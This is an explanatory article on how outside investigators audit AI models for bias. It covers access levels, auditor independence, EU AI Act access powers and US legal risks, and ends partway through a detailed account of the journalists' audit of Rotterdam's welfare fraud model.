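# How Outside Investigators Audit AI Models for Bias: Access, Methods and Reporting

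## What a model-level bias audit examines and who carries one out

A bias audit of an AI model tests whether the model treats some people worse than others because of their sex, race, age, disability or a similar trait. Some of these models are small statistical formulas that turn personal records into scores, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which employers and agencies also use to read and grade documents about people. The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. The deployer is often a different organisation that knows little about how the model was built. An external investigator, or auditor, is not part of either one.

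Social scientists have long tested employers for bias by sending them identical job applications under different names and comparing the replies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* traces bias audits of algorithms back to these field experiments. As in the experiments, the investigator needs a specific hypothesis, such as that a model scores women lower than men. Finding no bias by sex doesn't show whether the model is biased by race or age. In a model-level audit, unlike an experiment on an employer, the investigator may also be able to examine the data used to develop the model and the calculations inside it.

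### One applicant's record, from training data to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a laboratory technician at a hospital. She has eight years of laboratory experience and spent four years out of work raising children. The hospital scores applicants with a model it bought.

Bias can enter years before she applies, when the developer chooses what the model should predict. The hospital wants good technicians, but its records don't show who is good, so the developer uses the rating that managers gave each new employee after a year instead. If managers rated women too harshly, the model learns to do the same. It will also look accurate, because the developer checks its predictions against the same ratings. The ratings also cover only people the hospital hired. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that tools designed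 on data that under-represent some workers can shut out qualified people. If few past technicians had taken a career break, the model has little data for assessing an applicant who has.

Software then turns her application into fields such as years of experience and years out of work. The developer may have deliberately left out sex, but years out of work still give information about it, because mothers take more career breaks than fathers do. This makes the field a proxy, meaning an input that is correlated with a protected trait without being the trait itself. Language skill, for example, is a proxy for ethnic origin.

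Training sets a weight for each field. Say the finished model is this sum:

score = 42 + 4 × (years of experience) − 3 × (years out of work)

She gets 42 + 32 − 12 = 62. A man with the same eight years and no break gets 74. The hospital invites everyone who scores 70 or more, so he gets an interview and she does not. An investigator who changed "female" to "male" on her form would get 62 again, because the formula has no field for sex. Whether a four-year break deserves a 12-point penalty depends on whether people who take breaks do the job worse.

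The threshold is also a choice, often made by the deployer. At a threshold of 60, both applicants would get interviews, so the 12 points would make no difference. The final step is the decision, where a recruiter who reconsiders rejected men but never rejected women adds unequal treatment that examining the formula cannot reveal.

With a large language model, the route is much the same but harder to trace. The developer trained the model on a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with hiring. The hospital supplies written instructions and the application, and the model returns a grade or a few sentences of assessment. Nobody can read the penalty for a career break off a formula, and the applicant's name, hobbies and wording may all act as proxies at once.

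### The model, the organisation and the whole decision

A model-level audit covers the part of this example from the training data to the score. An audit of the organisation examines the hospital's conduct, including who approved the purchase, whether anyone tested the model first, and what happens to complaints. An audit of the whole decision process would follow applicants from the job advertisement to the offer, including the recruiter's role.

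An audit of a model and an audit of the organisation using it can produce different results for the same hospital. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part examined alone. The paper is about safety audits of leading AI companies, but the mistake is just as easy to make with bias. A model can pass every test while recruiters override it in favour of men. A hospital with exemplary paperwork can also be using a formula that penalises mothers, and only someone who examines the formula or its results will find out.

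A law or contract that calls for an "audit" may mean either a narrow test or a broad review. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "bias audit" only for the narrow test of inputs and outputs, and calls the broad review, which covers organisational processes and human behaviour, a "regulatory inspection". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that many legal provisions do not specify whether the auditor should examine the full life of a system or only parts of it.

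### What counts as discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The protected traits vary between countries.

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of such a trait. A formula that deducted five points for being female would be a clear example. The nearest American term is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the US, occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The career-break penalty may be an example. According to the National Law Review, someone bringing a disparate-impact claim does not have to prove that anyone intended the result.

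Measuring a disparity does not by itself show that anyone broke the law. Under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, the claimant must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Audit results bear most directly on the first step, but an investigator who finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap can also help show that such an alternative exists.

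American federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact reasoning. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, however, and the National Law Review noted after the June opinion that an agency cannot repeal the statute.

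A disparity between groups also does not show which individuals were treated unfairly. Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply to the hospital, and it invites 250 of the men and 90 of the women to interview. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, is 50% for men and 30% for women. Dividing the women's rate by that of the most favoured group, here the men, gives an impact ratio of 0.6. At the men's rate, 150 women would have been invited, 60 more than were. These figures don't show which 60 of the 210 rejected women would have been invited, or even that any particular woman was rejected because of bias, since the two groups may differ in experience. To test whether bias affected one applicant, the investigator has to change something in her record and score it again, and the result may not hold for another woman. Enforcement agencies make the same distinction.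 Until December 2026 large US employers had to file yearly counts of their workers by race and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that investigators often started with those counts but usually needed more evidence to prove discrimination.

### Four kinds of access

The tests an investigator can run depend on how much the developer or deployer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of access, most of which take their names from software testing.

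With black-box access, the investigator can only submit inputs and see outputs. She sends the technician's application to the hospital's model and gets back "do not invite".

Grey-box access adds some internal information, and the amount depends on what the developer reveals. For the same application, the investigator now sees the raw score of 62, which shows how far the applicant fell short. With a language model, the investigator might see the probability it gave to answering "yes" rather than "no".

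White-box access lets the investigator inspect and run the model itself. With the hospital's formula, she can read the −3 beside "years out of work". A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, has no such readable line. She gets its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an application, and has to work out what they mean. A developer worried about theft can let her run any analysis on the developer's own machines without letting her copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

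Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The hospital's file of managers' ratings is one example. An investigator would look there for harsh ratings of women, and can have the file with or without access to the model.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, while Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its underlying reasoning.

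### Who investigates, and with what powers

| Investigator | Who pays | What they can compel | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Newsrooms, outside funders | Public bodies' records, where information law allows | Anything from a private developer |
| Academics | Universities, research grants | Some data from very large online platforms, for researchers vetted under EU law | Models or data from most employers and vendors |
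| Civil society groups | Donations, grants | Evidence, if a court orders disclosure | Anything on their own authority |
| Hired auditors | Usually the developer or deployer | What the contract promises | Anything outside it, often including publication |
| Regulators | Public budgets | Documents and data within their legal remit | Anything beyond that remit |

The investigators with the least power have produced much of the best-known work. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Gender Shades*, a study by the academics Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, ran photographs through three companies' face-analysis systems and found that they misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women most often. In Britain, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants went to court to force an examination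 of the Home Office's visa algorithm. Records requests sometimes yield more than documents, as they did for the journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare fraud model.

Outside investigators can find bias that official testers miss. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Outsider Oversight* that the US government's standards institute had tested commercial face recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after *Gender Shades* was published, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

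A regulator may also choose not to use its powers. The EEOC can subpoena an employer's demographic data. But in September 2025 it told its field offices to close all investigations based on disparate impact by the end of that month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and a former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency for dropping her case. A rejected applicant whose case was dropped in the same way would have to bring the claim herself.

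### Why the independence of hired auditors is in dispute

Whether work by uninvited outsiders counts as an "audit" depends on the definition. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses the word only for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system. That definition favours auditors with a contract, but a contract can raise doubts about their independence. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the company under audit pays for most third-party algorithmic audits. The paper ranks auditors paid this way below those who are appointed and paid by another party and have enforceable rights of access.

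An auditor who wants to be hired again may go easy on the client. The best evidence for this comes from other industries, and Raji and colleagues collect much of it. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool of public money than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their own emissions inspector tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Studies disagree on whether compulsory rotation of auditors is an effective remedy, partly because auditors who move on take their hard-won knowledge of the firm with them.

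Nobody has run that kind of trial on AI audits. The available evidence is a handful of cases, two of them from hiring software. Pymetrics, a vendor of recruitment tests, agreed to a "cooperative audit" in which it helped frame the auditors' questions. HireVue, which sells AI assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set the audit's scope and handled public communication about the results. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for the risk that a company gains credit for a review too weak or too controlled to justify it. Outsiders had little chance to check the auditors' measurements in these two cases, though none of this proves the measurements were wrong.

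An audit can still criticize the company that pays for it. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights, and the final report in 2020 plainly condemned several of its decisions, but nothing obliged the company to act on the recommendations. Investigators the company doesn't pay also face pressures. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that journalists, researchers and campaign groups rely on outside funders, who can steer what they investigate. Brundage and colleagues note that an assessor who depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism.

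So a reader learns rather little from the label "third-party". Raji and colleagues argue that when the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may in practice be no different from a company checking itself. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, sets criteria for auditors' independence but still lets the platform appoint them. Reformers have proposed that auditors be paid by insurers, through an industry levy or from a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues discuss all of these options but decline to endorse one because there is still little evidence about how well they work.

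Auditors who use AI can also lose their independence for a technical reason. *Who Audits Whom* points out that two systems built on the same underlying model tend to share blind spots, and that a language model used as a judge gives higher ratings to text it would have written. An investigator with no financial tie to the hospital's vendor could still wrongly find no bias by asking a language model to grade the fairness of assessments that the same model wrote.

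## How outside investigators obtain access

How much outside investigators can see, and what they are allowed to do with it, depends largely on how they get access. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and start testing it the same day. But the journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare fraud model needed nearly two years to get its files, and they received the training data only because officials sent it by accident, as Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

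### Using the model as a customer or an applicant

An ordinary account gives an investigator black-box access. Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets her software send thousands of applications and record the replies. Some APIs also return output probabilities, which makes the access grey-box. She can start within minutes and pays only for what she uses, but she has to accept the developer's terms of service. The developer withholds the weights, the training data and its own test results, usually as trade secrets. She also can't see the hospital's instructions to the model, so she has to guess at them or write her own.

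Scoring models for hiring or credit are rarely open to the public. The hospital's vendor sells only to employers, so an investigator who wants a score has to find a cooperative employer or apply for a job herself. Investigators have traditionally invented applicants, but this may break the application site's rules.

### Public records requests

Every US state and many national governments have freedom of information laws, which let people ask public bodies for documents. These laws generally don't cover private companies, so an investigator could use them in the technician's case only if the hospital were public.

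The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, used public records requests to study Fraudcaster, a program that US cities and states buy to look for benefits fraud. According to Feathers, many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Some released their contracts with the vendor, which listed what the vendor had to deliver, such as validation tests of the system. When EPIC asked for the test results, agencies stonewalled or said they were proprietary or confidential. EPIC had not even asked for the code or the training data. Feathers seldom asks for them either, because American agencies and appeals bodies have held that the public has no right to the most detailed information about privately built algorithms.

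A contract is a good first document to request from an agency because it can show which test reports exist and what the agency calls them, so the next request can name them. Agencies can refuse requests on grounds of trade secrecy. They also withhold personal records to protect privacy, and those that investigate fraud may argue that publishing a model's inputs would help people evade detection.

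### Agreements with the developer or deployer

A company willing to have its model examined can share data under a contract. The academics who audited pymetrics, a recruitment-test vendor, worked under such a contract. The investigator gets what the contract lists, which might be a sample of past applicants with the names removed, or the code as well. The company may withhold the rest because privacy law restricts the sharing of applicants' records, because the code contains trade secrets, or because the data belong to its clients. Neither side faces a deadline to sign, so negotiations can take months.

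These contracts usually require confidentiality and limit what else the investigator may do with the data. Many also let the company read the findings before publication. Investigators have the most reason to negotiate over who decides what is confidential, since a company with that power can block publication of an unwelcome result by labeling it a trade secret.

If an organisation cannot release its records, the investigator can write code for the staff to run on the real data. She gets back only totals, such as selection rates for women and men. Journalists tested Amsterdam's welfare model remotely in much this way. The arrangement removes the main privacy objection, though the organisation may still withhold totals for very small groups because they could identify someone. The investigator also has to trust the staff to run her code unchanged, on the right model and on all the records.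 She can reduce the need for trust by watching the run or by adding a calculation whose answer she already knows.

A hired auditor may get more access than other outside investigators, including raw data, code and time with the engineers, on a schedule fixed in advance. In exchange, the client usually sets the scope and may control what the auditor publishes, as HireVue did.

### Disclosure through the courts

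Someone who sues over a decision can ask the court to order the other side to produce documents. This is the only way a private person can force a private company to hand over documents, but it requires grounds to sue and produces only what is relevant to the case. If the company claims trade secrecy, the judge may limit disclosure to the lawyers and their experts, so an investigator who is not working for one of the parties may never see the material.

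Michigan's experience suggests how slow and incomplete access can be. In 2013 the state launched MiDAS, a program for detecting unemployment fraud. It had a 93% error rate and automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of eligible people. A decade later, Feathers found that the claimants' lawyers had learned most of what they knew about the program from state and federal lawsuits, and one lawyer still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the source code, but it died in committee.

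### What European regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the most detailed access powers described here. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the Act, the developer is a "provider", and the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The hospital's model would normally count as high-risk.

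Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, which the July amendments did not change, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. These authorities are the national bodies that police products on sale. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, and for police or migration systems it is usually the data protection authority. In the hospital's case, the data would include the file of managers' ratings. The authorities can get access remotely, through an API or similar tools.

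Getting the source code is harder. The authority must give reasons, and it must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Article 74 does not mention model weights. This hardly matters for the hospital's formula, because the −3 beside "years out of work" should appear in the documentation or the code. But the code used to train a neural network doesn't contain the numbers that training produced. An authority that wanted those numbers would probably have to rely on its general powers under EU product-safety law, which Article 74 preserves. The requirements do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

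The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the regulator for some systems. Since the July amendments, it alone supervises most systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the language models behind chatbots). It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. The national authority would still be in charge if the hospital's vendor had built its tool on another company's language model, but the case would go to the AI Office if the language model's developer had sold the tool.

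The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and several more. It can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and preserve data that an investigation may need. It can also inspect premises and appoint outside experts and auditors. A company that resists faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

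#### Requests from equality bodies

Bodies that enforce discrimination law may know far more about bias than a product regulator does. Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, any national public body that supervises or enforces EU law on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the information and documentation it needs for its mandate. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke that law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the high-risk system. The authority must organise the testing within a reasonable time and involve the requesting body closely.

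Before the July amendments, the body could itself request documentation about the high-risk uses listed in the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It must now send its requests to that authority, which must obtain any missing material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". Requests can now cover information as well as documents and are no longer limited to the listed uses. According to recitals in the European Union's amending regulation, these bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to approach the company directly.

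The Act sets no deadline in days for either documents or tests, so an equality body could lose time under the new arrangement if its country's market surveillance authority is slow or understaffed. Article 77 is still one of the more useful provisions for outsiders, because each member state must publish a list of the bodies that hold these powers. A campaign group that has found a suspicious pattern can take it to one of these bodies and suggest a test.

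#### Evaluations of general-purpose models

*Article 92* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly. The Office can do this to check a provider's compliance when requests for information have not settled the matter, or to investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the most capable models, including harm to fundamental rights. Bias in a single employer's hiring tool would probably not qualify, but the Office could argue that bias in a language model used by thousands of employers does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider that refuses access can be fined.

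The article itself refers only to APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, goes much further. The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. It may ask for everything the provider's own employees can reach, which amounts to full white-box access. The decision ordering access sets the time limit. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep the tests secret, so that the provider can't adjust the model to do well on them.

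Outside investigators can take part if the Commission appoints them as independent experts, normally after a public call for applications. The Commission must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the candidate has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The contract check could count against auditors whose income comes from AI companies. The provider may object to an appointment. An appointment gives experts excellent access to a model, but they must keep what they learn confidential, which limits what they can publish about it.

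All these powers come with confidentiality duties. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) describes the resulting pattern for general-purpose models, in which more sensitive information reaches fewer people. The public gets a summary of the training content, while authorities can see more under confidentiality. None of these articles gives journalists, academics or campaign groups a right to examine a model. They can complain to a regulator, and good black-box evidence makes a complaint harder to ignore.

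### Sensitive data and Article 4a

An investigator usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic minorities worse. European data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so this prohibition would not prevent a test of the hospital's model for bias against women.

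The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but no one else. The European Union's amending regulation replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A hospital could now rely on the exception, as well as its vendor. The article permits the newly covered groups to process this data but does not require them to test for bias.

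The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and strong security and privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation, protect them.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
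- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter test.

Article 4a does not directly help outside investigators. It covers only providers and deployers, and they cannot use it to pass sensitive records to a journalist or a university because it bans access by other parties. A hired auditor working under the provider's instructions could arguably count as one of its authorised people rather than another party, but the text is unclear on this point, and a cautious company may refuse access. An investigator who collects her own data needs a different legal basis, such as the explicit consent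 of the people concerned or national rules for research or journalism.

The article may help her indirectly, because a developer can no longer so easily claim that data protection law prevents it from checking for ethnic bias. The ban applies to the sensitive records, not to statistics calculated from them, so the developer could run her test internally and send her the totals, as long as no one can be identified from them. The Amsterdam arrangement fits these rules better than handing over a dataset does.

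### The legal risks of uninvited testing

Investigators who test without permission worry most about terms of service. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the terms of leading generative AI companies prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, and researchers who go ahead risk a ban or legal action. In interviews reported by Lawfare, one participant described a decision not to go ahead because the terms forbade it. After terms of service, the concerns participants mentioned most often were the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, US copyright law, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

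The risk varies with the method. Sending a chatbot two CVs that differ only in the name looks much like ordinary use, but creating false accounts, sending more automated queries than the terms allow, or getting round a technical barrier is riskier.

Christian Sandvig and other academics wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender. This meant creating accounts with false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. The researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". In 2016, before running the study, they sued the US government, arguing that applying the Act to their plan violated their right to free speech (*Sandvig v. Barr*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

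In March 2020 Judge John D. Bates concluded, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The planned research was therefore legal under the Act, so he dismissed the case as moot. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, counts this as a win for the researchers, although the judge never decided the free-speech question.

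The decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia (ZwillGen, 2020). DisputeSoft's *Studying Algorithmic Bias Using Fake Online Accounts Does Not Violate the CFAA* notes that website owners can still bring civil claims to enforce their terms. The US Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but left open whether contractual limits can make access unauthorised.

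Copyright law poses a separate risk because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI, including the sharing of results and methods, but the Copyright Office recommended refusal, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The head of the office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* adds that another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

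If the obstacle is the platform's control, some common testing techniques may not breach Section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests that researchers could use this point to answer a legal threat. Breaking encryption to reach a model is probably still illegal. For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on new exemptions. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

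### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise, made by a company or written into law, that researchers who follow agreed rules will not be punished for testing. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out the fullest version of the proposal. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts over good-faith research, even when the results embarrass the company. Researchers would promise to protect privacy and to avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

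In July 2023, the largest AI companies voluntarily pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the pledge. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. However, a study of whether a model marks down women's applications may not count as security research, and the policy does not prevent companies from suing.

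In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their software, published a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover research into unintended behaviour and outputs, which could include tests of bias. It binds only the companies that adopt it. An investigator who wanted to test the hospital's hiring model would have to check whether the vendor had adopted the text, and if not, ask for written permission or accept the risk of testing without it.

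## A complete audit: Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the code for Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, the finished model and its training data, a combination that outsiders almost never get. They published their results in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes the audit in enough detail for a reader to follow it from the first request to the last result.

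Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, too many for its staff to interview regularly. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to help choose whom to check for breaches of the rules. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and a city alderman told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts that this gave the journalists specific claims to test.

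### Getting the files

The team sent more than 100 records requests across Europe. It usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning to predict fraud and what kinds of data it used. If the answers were unfriendly, the team asked for technical documents first and left the code for later, because an agency that wants to refuse can reject a broad request on procedural grounds.

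Of the dozens of cities the team contacted, only Rotterdam released its code. It also sent its evaluations of the model, its handbook for data scientists, and a list of the input variables with their relative importance. The journalists read the code and noticed that the model file was missing. The code contained instructions for training a model, but nobody could calculate a person's score without the file that training had produced.

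The city withheld that file for another year. It argued that people could use the file to game the system, and European records laws let public bodies refuse requests on that ground. The journalists replied that the most influential input was age, which nobody can change. This argument is weaker for inputs a claimant controls, such as how often she emails the city.

Meanwhile the two sides discussed compromises. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic data, which are invented records with similar statistics. The journalists could have used these to train and test their own model, but not to audit the city's. At another point the city agreed to let them run tests on the real data in its basement, on a computer with no network connection, and take away only totals. It backed out both times. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal, and its chairwoman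 asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to release the file. The Pulitzer Center's account attributes the release to the informal negotiations, while Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) adds that the city also faced possible court action.

The city still refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent an HTML file of histograms showing how the values of each variable were distributed. The journalists found the individual records in the code behind the charts. The file contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but each row described a real person on welfare. The city later confirmed the mistake and reported it to its privacy officer.

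The journalists moved the file to secure storage, restricted access to it, and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. They decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. None of the people in the file had agreed to this. The team could have run its experiment without the records, as the Pulitzer Center piece acknowledges, so the case for keeping them rested on the public interest in a more reliable audit. The real records let the journalists compare the scores of actual women and men, and the same comparison gave a different result on the synthetic records they later generated.

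### How the model calculated a score

The model learned from 12,707 people the city had already investigated, each labelled by whether investigators had found a violation. The label did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form. Each record had 315 inputs, including age, sex, district, relationship history and the number of days at the current address. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which reproduces the main WIRED story, 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' judgements of people. The software turned any comment in the general comments field into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language.

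The model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions whose answers determine a number. *rotterdam risk scores*, a page by the developer of a public interface to the model, follows one invented person through a tree. She had her first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at her address for less than 4,550 days and has had few different kinds of appointment report. After some further questions, she gets a value of 0.0066.

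That number means little on its own because Rotterdam's model has 500 trees, each trained to correct some of the errors left by the trees before it. To score someone, the software combines the 500 values and rescales the result to a number between 0 and 1. Since each answer determines which question comes next, the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's. Unlike the hospital's formula, which had a visible −3 beside "years out of work", this model has no single number that gives the penalty for being a woman, so the journalists had to run it and compare the scores.

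The city ranked everyone on welfare by score and treated the top tenth as high-risk. It typically investigated between 1,000 and 1,500 of them a year, partly because it could not investigate the same person two years in a row. Accounts of what happened to them differ. Lighthouse Reports describes document checks, home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and people losing their benefits over small errors. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city executive told the council that the model had only selected people for a "re-examination", a routine interview, and that fraud investigations never used an algorithm. But the city's own privacy assessment of a planned successor, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), acknowledges that a re-examination has a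 considerable impact on the person called in. An unequal chance of selection would therefore matter even on the city's account.

An internal evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting violations than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement held in practice, about 32 of every 100 people the model picked would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been checked despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is hard to reconcile with a 50% improvement, but neither assessment suggests that the model worked well.

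### What the training data revealed

People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, but the training data included only 52 of them, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. Age was also the model's most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one. The model had plenty of cases from which to learn how 40-year-olds differed from 60-year-olds, but only a few dozen from which to learn about people in their early twenties.

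The city built the training data from random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% of those checked at random. This gap suggests that a large share of the records came from tips and themed investigations.

Mixing these sources can create a false pattern. Suppose most of the women in the data came from tips, most of the men came from random checks, and tips uncover more violations. The model would then associate being a woman with breaking the rules, even if women and men broke them equally often. The journalists couldn't tell whether this had happened to any group, because the city declined to say how it had selected each person.

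The data also had a simpler fault in one input, a numerical code for the language a person spoke. About half the records had the code 0, and the city did not know what it meant. Yet people with that code were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

### Comparing real groups

The first of the two tests checks for statistical parity, meaning that two groups have the same chance of a high-risk score:

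P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here P is a probability, d = 1 means the model rates someone high-risk, and the vertical bar means "given that". G marks the group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The journalists scored the real training records and took the top tenth as high-risk, as the city did. If a trait made no difference, about 10% of the people with it would fall in that top tenth. Almost 17% of parents did, so they were overrepresented by a factor of nearly 1.7. People with money problems were overrepresented by the same factor.

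Rotterdam's code already contained a similar check for sex, age, district and relationship status. The city told the journalists that it had never used this script, though it had run comparable tests of its own.

This test does not show why a gap exists. Parents might score higher because they have children or because of something else parents tend to have in common, such as a long relationship in the past.

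### Changing one characteristic

For the second test, controlled statistical parity, the journalists held everything else constant:

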